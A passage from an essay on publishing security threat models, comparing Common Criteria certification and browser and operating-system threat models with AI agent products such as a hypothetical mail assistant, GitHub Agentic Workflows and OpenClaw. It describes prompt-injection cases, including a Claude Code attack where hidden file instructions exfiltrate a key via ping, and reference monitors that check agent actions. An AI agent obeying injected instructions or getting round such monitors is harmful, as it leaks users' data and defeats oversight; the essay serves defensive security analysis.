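Vendors may therefore withhold how a defence works, but they must publish which threats it counters and which assumptions it depends on. The certification body must approve the edited security target, which has to be "a real representation" of the full one. Mavaddat doubts that an edited threat model keeps its meaning, but the rules are based on the view that readers can understand a product's limits without seeing its proprietary design. Vendors have since published thousands of security targets under these rules. This shows that companies can tolerate the rules, but it doesn't show whether publication helped attackers.

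The EU's own certification scheme, the EUCC, is based on the same standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) repeats the 2006 rules almost word for word, but protects the threats, policies and assumptions only as far as readers need them to understand the scope of the evaluation. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish the security target behind every certificate and make it available in English. Certification bodies must also publish a description of any threats that the evaluated functions do not counter, if these matter to potential users.

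Under the Commission's rules, a vendor that analyses a vulnerability in a certified product must restrict access to any details of how to exploit it. The mail assistant's developer would have to disclose that its summaries are unguarded, but not a message that distorts them.

### Templates for a class of products

A protection profile is a template for a whole class of products, such as passports or payment terminals. It sets out the threats, assumptions and requirements once, and each vendor in the class bases its own security target on them. A profile for agent products would spare buyers from comparing threat tables that each developer has organised differently.

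Profiles are optional, and they take a lot of time and effort to write, as Jarvis (2004) observed in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. The lists that the European Commission adopted in December 2025 cover identity documents, SIM cards, tachographs and similar hardware, and include no profile for AI systems. An agent developer could still apply for an EU certificate, since the rules let applicants define a security target without a profile. For ordinary software, the iTC for Application Software, whose members come from industry, government, laboratories and universities, sets out in its *APP SW supporting doc* how to evaluate products against a general application profile. A mail assistant's harness is also an application, so a profile for agents might start there and add prompt injection.

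### One threat in Windows 2000

Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) was part of one of the best-known evaluations. Leftover data is one threat to any operating system, because the system reuses memory and disk space for different programs. If it doesn't clear the space first, one user may be able to read what another left behind.

Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated against the Information Systems Security Organization's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The labels that sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d* extracts from this profile include nine objectives and seven assumptions but no threats, so a reader has to infer from each objective which attack it should stop. The objective for leftover data, O.RESIDUAL_INFORMATION, matches the requirement FDP_RIP (residual information protection) in the standard's catalogue. In *Chapter 2. Security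 Administration*, part of its guidance for the evaluated system, Microsoft says the product meets this requirement because Windows leaves no residual information in the resources that it passes to users' programs.

*Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the National Information Assurance Partnership, the US body that oversaw the evaluation, lists "object reuse" among Microsoft's own tests, with FDP_RIP beside it. The laboratory ran all of Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller. It ran each manual test on one configuration and wrote further tests for areas it thought Microsoft had covered poorly.

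Outsiders can't trace the threat beyond this point, because the laboratory's test plan and the second part of its evaluation report are proprietary. Readers learn that the product passed a test of whether it clears memory, but they can't repeat the test. They also have to trust the laboratory, which belonged to Science Applications International Corporation, the same company that had prepared the security target for Microsoft.

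A hosted mail assistant faces a similar threat if text from one customer's mailbox stays in the harness's memory and reaches another customer. The developer could publish a claim that every customer's session starts with an empty context, along with the test, so that researchers could run it themselves.

### Assumptions that leave out the attacker

A vendor can satisfy every requirement in a security target and still leave customers exposed, because the target's assumptions determine which attackers are considered. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made this criticism in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* when Windows 2000 received its level 4 certificate in October 2002. He argued that an assurance level means nothing to a buyer who doesn't know the requirements. A program that always paints the screen red could earn a level 4 certificate for doing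 so, but it would be useless to someone who needs a black screen.

Shapiro then quoted the profile, which assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and was meant to protect against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It didn't cover determined attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents. He took this to mean that customers shouldn't connect the system to the internet, use it for email or install software from anyone they didn't trust completely.

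The assumptions about networks support him. Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* lists an assumption, A.PEER, that any other system with which Windows communicates is under the same management and follows the same security policy. Hardly any outside website or mail server would meet that condition. The equivalent for the mail assistant would be "All messages come from trusted senders", which a developer could use to remove prompt injection from the threat model without making any of its other claims false.

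Shapiro overstated parts of his case, though not in ways that weaken his point about the internet. He warned customers that they were "toast" if an employee turned against them, but the National Information Assurance Partnership wrote that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and might try to get around the controls. He also described a level 4 evaluation as a review of paperwork that reveals nothing about the quality of the software, but the laboratory had run many tests. He did acknowledge that no standard profile for operating systems was more complete at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems such as Linux met no better requirements.

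*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme case, a network camera whose certification report states that "attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the camera's local network. The evaluation therefore treated the network interface as trusted, and the laboratory probably never tested it. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that some vendors draw the evaluation boundary narrowly to avoid scrutiny instead of fixing the product.

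Defenders of publication can reply that outsiders found these assumptions because they were public. Shapiro could quote the profile, and others could check his reading. On 1 November 2002, three days after the certificate was issued, Jim Hughes wrote to a cryptography mailing list that the profile seemed inconsistent with the criticism because it also described an environment with "a moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, answered that the wording was unfortunate and blamed a kind of grade inflation among the standard's supporters. Three years later, Windows earned another certificate, and a reader commenting on Schneier (2005), *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification*, posted the same passage with a sentence Shapiro had left out, which described conforming products as suitable for commercial and government use.

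This is an advantage over a secret document, but the people in these exchanges were following security closely. A purchasing manager who saw only "level 4" would have missed the assumptions. The criticism also didn't remove the profile quickly. According to sec-certs' records, it stayed valid until December 2009. An agent developer could make such misunderstandings less likely by putting its most important assumptions next to its claims, where a buyer who reads the claims can't easily miss them.

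### What researchers found in the archive

Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that reads the public certification documents and matches the products to the US National Vulnerability Database. They covered 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of them, or about 7 percent. The true share is probably higher, since many flaws never enter the database. They checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 percent of the matches were correct. About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date.

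They also examined whether stricter evaluation went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, leaving out smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database. Assurance level was almost uncorrelated with the number of vulnerabilities. The rank correlation across 2,927 certificates was −0.02, where −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer vulnerabilities. The correlation with average severity was −0.28. Six of the nine specific requirements tested, including independent testing and vulnerability assessment, had correlations with severity between −0.24 and −0.35.

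Janovsky and colleagues call these relationships strong, which seems generous. A correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in ranks, and different kinds of product may go through different levels of evaluation. The study also can't show whether publication makes products safer, because it has no comparison group of similar products whose vendors kept their security targets secret.

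Its case studies reveal more about how outsiders use the documents. One team wanted to attack the chip in Google's Titan security key, which is hard to study directly, so they read public certification reports to find smart cards that used similar chips and gave them more control. They tried their attack on one of those cards as well as on the key. This is a clear case of attacker uplift, even though the attackers were academics. They then spent half a day to a day using the same kind of document to list other products at risk. With the sec-certs tool, a search took 15 minutes and found 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable library.

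Another case began with a timing flaw in a smart card from the company Athena, one of a group of vulnerabilities that their discoverers named Minerva. The card used a certified cryptographic library from Atmel. In the library's security target, Atmel described a secure set and a fast set of functions, and disclosed that the fast set had no protection against certain attacks that measure a chip's power use. The card's makers had probably used the fast set by mistake. Atmel had published the kind of warning an integrator needs, but it didn't prevent the error. The warning did allow outsiders to work out the likely cause, though a criminal could also have used it to look for other cards with the same mistake.

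Sometimes the documents contain the information defenders need, but defenders don't know what to look for. In June 2017 an Austrian company circulated a memo about a flaw, later known as ROCA, in two products. Estonia's government didn't learn until September, shortly before elections with online voting, that its identity cards had the flaw too. The cards used a different chip from the products in the memo, but the same version of Infineon's cryptographic library. When Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed the search, an automatic search starting from the two products didn't find the Estonian cards. An expert had to recognise that the cards and the products shared the library.

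Many documents together can also reveal things that no single one contains. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, mapped the references among 5,394 certificates and found about a dozen components on which at least a tenth of the certified products rely. They consider these a prime target for malicious actors. A developer who asks only what attackers could learn from its own threat model may therefore underestimate how much publishing it would help them. If many agent developers named the models and harness components they use, attackers could work out which one to study first.

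### Certificates for products that change every week

Certification under the Common Criteria typically takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Janovsky and colleagues. Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars certifying Windows 2000, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002) reported. By the time the certification was complete, Microsoft had been selling the next version, Windows XP, for a year. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* identifies the certified software as Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one hotfix. Customers who installed a later security patch no longer had the version the laboratory had examined.

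Under the EUCC, the product on sale must be "strictly identical" to the certified one, and a certificate normally lasts five years at most. After a minor change, the certification body can add a maintenance report. A change that may weaken the assurance behind the certificate is major and requires a new evaluation. The European Commission warns that even a bug fix may count as major, because its effects are hard to predict.

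A mail assistant updated weekly would go through about 156 versions in the time Microsoft needed to certify one, and 260 during a five-year certificate. Many of those changes would be harmless, but a new model might respond differently to injected instructions. A developer would struggle to show that switching models was a minor change without repeating much of the testing.

The EUCC has a faster patch procedure, which the laboratory assesses in advance. The vendor may release a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product. A patch that affects only functions outside the evaluated boundary leaves the certificate unchanged if the vendor reports it within five working days. The mail assistant's developer might therefore draw the boundary around the approval screen and the code that blocks the send tool, leaving the model outside. This would fit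 Dehghantanha's advice to treat the model as untrusted, and the developer could replace the model without changing the certified claim.

The certificate would then cover very little. It would give buyers no assurance about the summaries, and a developer that advertised "a certified assistant" would be repeating the camera maker's trick. A broad claim is risky too, because the certification body must withdraw the certificate if the product has an exploitable vulnerability that breaks the certificate's claims and has no remedy. A developer that claimed its model resists prompt injection could lose the certificate because of a single clever message, whereas programmers can usually repair a faulty approval screen.

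Vendors have also been less open about changes than about the original product. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 maintenance updates to products in which someone had found a vulnerability since certification. In one, issued three years after certification, the vendor fixed three flaws that had been public before the product received its certificate. In several others, vendors dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the evaluated boundary and left the reasons in an analysis that the public can't read. The researchers recommend publishing those analyses. An agent developer could follow this advice by recording, with each new version of its threat model, which threats it has newly excluded and why.

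Such a developer can use the format of a security target without paying for a certificate. It could update the boundary, threats, assumptions and claims with every release and publish its own test results beside them. It would lose the independent check, which the EU considers important enough to forbid self-assessment under the EUCC. The laboratories aren't entirely independent, though, since the vendors pay them, which Janovsky and colleagues regard as a conflict of interest. Without a laboratory, customers and outside researchers would have to do the checking, which is possible only if the claims are precise and they can test the product.

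## The record of published browser and operating system threat models

Browser and operating system developers publish threat models without paying a laboratory to check them. Outside researchers do much of the checking by reporting bugs, and the developers use the published model to decide which reports deserve a security fix. The developers can revise the model whenever the product changes.

Four of these models take different forms. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* is a long list of questions and answers from the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. Microsoft publishes its Security Servicing Criteria for Windows as a set of tables. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) is an academic paper that describes Google's phone operating system. The newest, *The Linux Kernel threat model*, is part of the Linux kernel documentation and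 dates from May 2026. The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.

| Product | Attackers it should withstand | Main promises | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A malicious website, even one that has taken over the process displaying its page | The site stays in its sandbox, away from the computer and from other sites' data | Anyone logged in as the user, malware on the user's account, denial of service |
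| Windows | Websites, other machines on the network, and users or programs without administrator rights | Ten boundaries, such as those between users, between programs and around the kernel | Administrators who reach the kernel, and ways around 16 secondary defences |
| Android | Thieves and border guards holding the phone, hostile networks, malicious apps and files | Nothing happens without the consent of the user, the app's developer and the platform | Phones with non-compliant system software, and apps that someone alters on the way to their first installation |
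| Linux kernel | A local user without special privileges | Users can keep their files, memory and traffic from each other and can't alter the kernel | The all-powerful root user, malicious disk images, fake USB devices, most physical attacks |

### How the developers draw the line

Chromium's reason for its largest exclusion is that no application can defend itself against someone who runs software from the user's own account, because that person can change the application. Chromium recommends other protections, such as encrypting the disk and giving each person a separate account, but warns that almost nothing will make a public computer safe.

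It also counts some failures of a feature as security bugs and excludes others. Chrome's Safe Browsing warns users about known malicious sites. Chromium doesn't count it as a security bug if Safe Browsing misses a malicious site, but does if a listed site can load without the warning. The mail assistant's developer could similarly promise that any message flagged by its filter for suspicious phrases never reaches the model, but not that the filter will flag every bad message.

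In 2018 Chrome's engineers had to rethink a more basic security boundary after researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a program read memory it should not be able to see. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Understanding Google's Post-Spectre threat model* quotes the engineers' explanation that Spectre affected anyone whose software runs code from several sources and tries to keep a security boundary inside a single address space, the memory belonging to one process. Chrome was affected when two websites shared a process. In Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, the attacker can already run any code inside the renderer, the process that displays a page. Chrome then relies on the sandbox around that process, on checks of the messages it sends to the rest of the browser, and on Site Isolation, which puts different sites in different processes.

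Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for a reported Windows flaw if the flaw violates the intent of a security boundary or feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it will by default only consider a change for a future version. Only components that Microsoft has named as boundaries count as boundaries.

Microsoft has a middle category of "defense-in-depth" features, between its promises and its exclusions. One is User Account Control, the prompt that appears before a program makes changes to the whole system. Microsoft keeps improving many of these features and pays for reports about some of them, but doesn't promise to fix flaws that let attackers bypass them. It reasons that an attacker who gets past one still needs to exploit another flaw or trick the user to do harm.

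When a vendor doesn't promise one protection, it may also be unable to promise others that depend on it. Shielded Virtual Machines are meant to protect a customer's data from a malicious administrator of the host computer, but they depend on administrators being unable to take over the kernel. Microsoft doesn't promise that, so it doesn't promise to fix flaws in Shielded Virtual Machines either. The mail assistant could have the same problem. If its approval screen showed a summary written by the model instead of the message itself, the promise of informed approval would depend on the model's resistance to prompt injection.

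Mayrhofer and colleagues list fifteen threats to Android in four groups. The physical threats run from a stranger within radio range to an abusive partner holding the unlocked phone. For a powered-off phone, the attacker may be a state. Google had shipped Android for about a decade before anyone formally published the model. The paper also identifies gaps in the implementation and cites Kerckhoffs for treating system and app code as public.

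Under Android's rules, an app doesn't have all the powers of the person using it. A malicious game can't read the banking app's files, even if it tricks the user into agreeing, because the bank's developer hasn't consented. A typical mail assistant has no third party whose consent is also required. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that people stop noticing prompts if they see one for every action, so Android tries not to hand hard security decisions to users. An agent developer who relies mainly on an approval screen goes against this advice, at least if the screen appears often.

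The Linux kernel developers wrote their threat model mainly to sort incoming security reports. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) blamed automated bug-finding tools for a rise in these reports, most of which described ordinary bugs. The developers still want to fix the bugs the threat model excludes, but in public and through the normal process. They also exclude flaws that an attacker can use only after breaking some other protection.

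The document's wording caused trouble within a month. It describes the kernel as giving local users a "fair share" of the machine's resources. A reader, Askar Safin, pointed out that someone could therefore report an unfair scheduler, the part that divides up processor time, as a secret security flaw. Greg KH (2026), in *Documentation*, answered, "Within reason of course, please use your best judgement." That answer may be enough for kernel developers, but a buyer comparing two mail assistants would have more difficulty applying it.

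### A report fixed and a report refused

Microsoft (2018) said it published the criteria to be transparent with researchers about which kinds of vulnerability it meant to fix, and it revised a draft after hearing from them. The history of User Account Control shows that classification affects which flaws get fixed. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, recounts that the User Account Control prompt soon proved too weak to be a hard boundary. Microsoft reclassified it as a feature and stopped prioritizing fixes for ways around it.

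Microsoft later built a successor called Administrator Protection. A Project Zero researcher reported several ways around it, and Microsoft fixed all of them, some before the official release and the rest through security bulletins. Both features are supposed to stop a program from quietly gaining administrator rights, but Microsoft was prepared to defend only the newer one. Its published list, last revised in May 2026, still doesn't name Administrator Protection, so a researcher who relied on the list alone would have expected Microsoft to refuse to fix the bypasses. The feature may be missing from the list because Microsoft switched it off in December 2025 over an application compatibility problem.

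Researchers at SafeBreach, a security company, got a different answer when they showed that an attacker with administrator rights could take over Windows Update, reinstall an old component with a known flaw, and use the flaw to run code in the kernel. According to SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*, Microsoft typically sees no boundary between an administrator and the kernel, and so no need for an immediate fix. SafeBreach objected in October 2024 that malware often obtains administrator rights, and that once in the kernel it can disable the security software meant to catch it. Two days earlier, Microsoft had extended its list to cover the Secure Kernel, a smaller and better isolated part of Windows, but had left the exclusion for the main kernel in place.

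Whether Microsoft was right is debatable, since an administrator can switch off many protections anyway. But SafeBreach knew which rule it was disputing, whereas the researcher who reported a flaw in Cursor learned of the exclusion only from the reply.

### Exclusions under pressure

Developers do sometimes relent and add a threat they had excluded. Chromium's threat model used to leave out fingerprinting, which means recognising visitors by the details of their browsers. In August 2019 Chromium added it, but only as a privacy problem, which does not qualify for a security reward, and described its remedies as long-term goals.

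More often, developers improve the defence without changing the exclusion. Criminals use malware to steal cookies, the small pieces of data that keep people logged in to websites. In July 2024 Google began encrypting Chrome's cookies on Windows with a key tied to the browser, which made them harder to steal for malware with only the user's privileges. Chromium's threat model still excludes infected machines. Microsoft does something similar with the Windows kernel. Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, finds it contradictory that Microsoft calls the step from administrator to kernel indefensible while defending it with signature checks on drivers and a blocklist of vulnerable ones. The two positions are consistent if Microsoft only means to make attacks harder, but a customer who reads only the exclusion will underestimate the protection.

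Attacks by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, made that exclusion harder to defend. Microsoft, which calls the group Diamond Sleet, says the group has used a rootkit (malware that hides deep in the system) called FudModule since October 2021. At first the hackers installed a legitimate driver with a known flaw and used it to get from administrator to kernel. Vojtěšek's *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit* describes how they later exploited a previously unknown flaw in a driver for AppLocker, a security feature that comes with Windows, so they no longer had to install a driver of their own.

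Vojtěšek's employer, Avast, reported the flaw, and Microsoft patched it in February 2024, an exception that the criteria allow. Petri's *Lazarus Group Exploits Windows Zero-Day Flaw in Rootkit Attacks* dates Avast's report, which included a working exploit, to August 2023, so the patch took about six months. These accounts don't establish whether the exclusion caused the delay, because they don't show how long Microsoft would have taken to patch a flaw that crossed a boundary.

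An even more troubling case involves fake USB devices, which the Linux threat model excludes. On 25 December 2024, plain-clothes officers in Belgrade detained a 23-year-old student activist, who switched off his Samsung phone and handed it over at the police station. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025) reconstructs what happened next from the phone's logs. At 20:24 someone connected a device made by Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-unlocking tools to the authorities. The device imitated a webcam, sound cards, a mouse and a touch pad in turn. Each one made the kernel load a different driver, and some of those drivers had flaws. Four minutes later the attackers had full control of the phone, and by 20:37 they had unlocked the screen.

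A developer had added special code for one model to the webcam driver in 2010. Linux developers fixed the driver in November 2024, and Google included the fix in Android's February 2025 update. Amnesty International estimated that the flaws could affect more than a billion Android devices.

Fourteen months after Amnesty International's account, the kernel developers nevertheless proposed to exclude emulated hardware from their definition of a vulnerability, and they kept the exclusion despite an objection on the public mailing list. Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that malicious USB devices are also a concern for ChromeOS and other systems, and that Cellebrite's tools use them in practice. In reply to an earlier message, Greg KH wrote that people who care about this threat, "as Android does but no one else", should send patches. Willy Tarreau, who wrote the document, explained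 that the kernel trusts the hardware it runs on, and added that developers often fix ordinary bugs faster than secret ones.

Two published threat models therefore disagree about the same code. Google's model for Android includes a thief with a locked phone, but the project that supplies the phone's kernel doesn't treat the thief's fake webcam as a security matter. Comparing the two documents shows that the phone's makers have to defend against that attack themselves. A similar disagreement would arise if the mail assistant's developer promised resistance to prompt injection and its model supplier disclaimed it.

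### Whether publication helped the attackers

The document could not have helped whoever built the USB exploit. Amnesty International first found traces of the exploit in mid-2024, almost two years before the Linux developers wrote down their exclusion. The drivers are open source, so whoever built the exploit could find the fifteen-year-old mistake in one of them without a policy statement.

Lazarus is a less clear case. Microsoft listed the administrator-to-kernel step as a non-boundary in January 2019, more than two years before the first known use of FudModule. The hackers could have learned the technique without the list, since anyone with a copy of Windows can practise loading a flawed driver. The list might have helped them predict how long a flaw would last, which matters because an attacker choosing between two flaws to build a tool around would prefer the one the vendor hasn't promised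 to patch. The hackers could also have guessed this from Microsoft's past updates, and nobody has shown that the list influenced them.

A published exclusion can help attackers indirectly. Island's *The Chromium Security Paradox* notes that Chromium's developers often close reports of local attacks with a link to the relevant FAQ answer. Island, which sells a browser for companies and so has a commercial interest in publicizing Chrome's limits, searched the bug tracker for that link and got a list of rejected reports. Attackers can run the same search to find techniques that Chromium has no plan to treat as vulnerabilities. The help comes from the reports, which are much more specific than the exclusion.

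Vendors handle threat models and the details of specific flaws differently. Chromium keeps its threat model public but normally hides serious bug reports until most users have the fix, then opens them within about 14 weeks of the repair. Amnesty International likewise described the USB attack but withheld the technical details of flaws that phone makers had yet to patch. An agent developer would find Chromium's schedule harder to copy for prompt injections, because the report of a flaw that no patch removes would stay hidden indefinitely.

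Google, Microsoft and the Linux developers have all stayed in business after publishing their threat models, which is some evidence that publication is not ruinous. Their survival is little evidence of whether publication made their products safer or less safe. There is no comparable browser or operating system with a secret threat model to compare them with, and attackers would have targeted products with billions of users anyway. These vendors can also send a fix to most of their users quickly, while a three-person company selling a mail assistant may take much longer to close a gap disclosed in its own threat model.

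### How far the comparison carries over to agents

Operating systems enforce their boundaries in code, while agents depend partly on a model's judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, proposes to reduce that dependence by treating the model as Windows treats an ordinary program. A reference monitor, which is code that the model cannot bypass, checks every action against a written policy before it happens. If the mail assistant's model tries to send tax documents to a stranger and the monitor blocks it, no violation has occurred, regardless of what happened inside the model. The developer can then publish the monitor's rule as a boundary in Microsoft's sense.

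*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems part by part. The model corresponds to a user whom anyone might trick, the harness to the kernel, and the tools to system calls, which programs use to request files or network access from the kernel. All four agents studied put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, so one tool's output could influence the next tool. This resembles Chrome before Site Isolation, when several websites could share one process. Chrome's engineers were able to put the websites in separate processes. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool a separate context with only the data it needs, but a developer can't separate a mail assistant's model from a message it has to read.

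Permissions are also harder to define for agents. An Android app does a fairly fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. The mail assistant's user may ask for a summary in the morning and a flight booking in the afternoon. Sending a passport number to an outside address would be a leak during the summary but part of booking the flight. Somebody has to turn each request into a policy, and if a language model does this, the boundary still depends on a model's judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects using a second model as the reference monitor because nobody can specify exactly what it will allow, or prove that it will keep to the specification.

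A rule in code can also be wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running ping, which tests a network connection. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read a secret key and ping an address containing it. Looking up that address sent the key to the attacker's server. Publishing the list of exempt commands would have shown this weakness to attackers, but also to researchers who might have reported it first.

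The biggest difference is in what developers would exclude. Chrome, Windows and Linux mostly exclude attackers who already have access to the user's account, administrator rights or control of the machine itself. Chrome's threat model still covers malicious websites, the attackers it routinely faces, and the mail assistant's equivalent is a stranger who sends an email. A developer who excluded prompt injection because no model can fully resist it would be applying Chromium's reasoning about infected machines to the equivalent of an ordinary web page. Chromium itself still accepts reports of web pages that make Chrome's AI features take harmful actions.

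The model's own resistance to injection fits better in Microsoft's middle category. The developer could list it as defence in depth, publish test results and pay for reports of new attacks, while making firm promises only about the approval screen and the code that blocks the send tool. Customers would then know which protections to rely on, but they would still have no firm promise about the summaries, because no reference monitor can check whether a summary is honest.

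A developer can write a good threat model and still ship an insecure product. Pirch and colleagues ran sixteen attacks on their four agents in the recommended default settings, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All sixteen succeeded against OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant with a formal threat model. Seven succeeded against IronClaw, a similar agent built mainly for security, and another four didn't apply to it. OpenClaw's auditing component searched for a risky command called eval but missed it if the brackets were on a different line.

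Pirch and colleagues found "blatant gaps" between OpenClaw's documented security plans and its code, the kind of gap Mavaddat feared readers would overlook. They derived their attacks from the principles of operating system security, not from OpenClaw's own claims, so a successful attack doesn't necessarily show that OpenClaw broke a promise. Finding out how many of the sixteen successful attacks did would require comparing each one with what OpenClaw's developers had claimed and disclaimed.

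## A survey of what agent developers have published

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) records what the developers of 30 agent products had made public by 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five were browser agents, and thirteen were platforms that companies use to build agents for their own work. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The share of missing entries was highest for the business platforms (66 percent), followed by the browser agents (60 percent) and the chat assistants (44 percent).

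### What the AI Agent Index measured

The researchers used language models with web search to find 95 candidates. They kept the 30 that were autonomous, general-purpose, open to the public and important by some measure, such as search volume or the developer's market value. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product from documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. To keep the answers consistent, each person handled the same fields for every product, and a colleague checked each entry. The researchers did not test the products. Developers had four weeks to correct a draft, but fewer than a quarter replied, and they gave substantive comments on only four products. An empty entry therefore means that the researchers found no public information, though the developer may still have done the work.

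None of the 45 fields covers threat models. The eight safety fields are guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent where it can do only limited damage), the types of risk the developer evaluated, internal safety tests, outside tests, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. They touch on all four of Shostack's questions when combined with the technical fields on what an agent can see and do, but no field records the developer's assumptions, exclusions or residual risk. The mail assistant's developer could fill in all eight safety fields without disclosing that nothing guards the summaries.

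The Index therefore can't show how many of the 30 products had a public threat model. Eighteen had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Kohnfelder and Shostack would count the rules of some such programmes as threat models.

Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That number may be too high, because they count only two in a case study in the same paper, and their entry for Claude Code refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* compares the four with the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy, which leaves nine without a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

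The researchers also considered whether their list of gaps could lead attackers to poorly protected products. They decided the benefits outweighed this risk, because every entry came from public information and they disclosed no new vulnerabilities. That reasoning is fair for an index, since an attacker learns very little about how a product works from an empty field, but a threat model contains much more that an attacker could use.

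The Index is now almost a year old, and its rules excluded small projects and coding-only tools. In 2026, developers it doesn't cover published some of the most detailed documents about agent security.

### Threat models as a filter for bug reports

By the spring of 2026, AI tools were producing vulnerability reports faster than many open-source maintainers could read them. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, warns that each report can take hours or days to evaluate and may not describe a vulnerability under the software's threat model. For example, if a program needs full control of the machine to run, its ability to take privileged actions is not a vulnerability. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), from OpenSSF and CNCF, includes threat models, security policies and reporting guidelines in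 its advice on handling large numbers of AI-assisted reports.

According to *not a security issue* (2026), maintainers usually write down an exclusion each time a bad report arrives, and only later explain the reasoning that connects the exclusions. The essay calls such a list "the threat model restated as concrete cases" and estimates that most projects could state the underlying model in three or four paragraphs.

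Building a list of limits from bad bug reports is an easy way to start, but it produces a document for people who report bugs. The list covers only what people happened to report. Customers may need to know about other limits, including some so obvious to security researchers that nobody would bother to report them.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a service called GitHub Actions that runs automated jobs, such as testing code after every change. With Agentic Workflows, an AI agent can update documentation or write tests as part of these jobs, without supervision. The agent may read web pages and bug reports that strangers wrote.

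GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the legitimate ones. GitHub's *Security Architecture* goes further and assumes that an attacker can take over a whole container, the isolated environment in which a component runs. Chrome's engineers made a similar assumption about the process that displays a web page. Under these assumptions, GitHub can't count the model's good behaviour as a defence, and that constraint shapes most of its design.

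Every process in a GitHub Actions job can normally access the passwords and tokens stored on the machine, so GitHub puts the agent in a separate container without them. When the agent calls its language model, a proxy outside the container adds the login token. A gateway holds the credentials for other tools, and a firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach.

The agent can read the project but can't change it. If it tries to open a pull request (a proposed change to the code), another component stores the request until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks whether the person who set up the workflow allowed this kind of change, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. A separate AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and the job stops if it finds any. A different process with write permission makes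 the change only after these checks.

Under the same design, the mail assistant's model would never hold the login token for the mailbox. It would put its replies in a queue for separate code to check and send. An injected instruction could still produce a bad reply, but the model couldn't send it.

GitHub excludes attacks on the hardware and on cryptography, as well as side channels and covert channels, which leak information through indirect signs such as timing. It also explains what each layer of the design can't do, which an integrator needs to know. If an attacker breaks the virtual machine, the firewall or the gateway, the protections built on top may fail too. If the customer grants too many permissions, the system will enforce them as granted. GitHub also warns that the proxy doesn't check which code inside the agent's container is using it.

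GitHub gives much less evidence of how well its defenses work. It describes thorough logging, which helps investigators after an incident, but gives no figure for how often its checks miss an attack. By default, the AI agent that inspects the output uses the same AI engine as the agent that produced it, so an instruction that fooled one might also fool the other.

The two documents also differ on which files the agent can access. In one, GitHub makes the machine's whole file system readable except for selected parts, which it hides. The other describes a mode in which the agent can also write to the user's home directory. Neither gives a version, so a customer can't tell whether the design changed or the documents describe different settings.

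### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that withstood none of Pirch and colleagues' sixteen attacks, takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging services and can run commands on its owner's computer. Users can add extensions called "skills" from the ClawHub marketplace. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), dated 4 February, lists 22 threats under the headings of MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. For each threat, it gives the method of attack, the affected components, the existing defences, the residual risk and a recommended improvement.

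The developers rated the residual risk as critical for four threats, high for eight, medium for eight and low for two. Their entry for direct prompt injection reads "Detection only, no blocking; sophisticated attacks bypass". In another entry, they disclosed that OpenClaw stores login tokens unencrypted.

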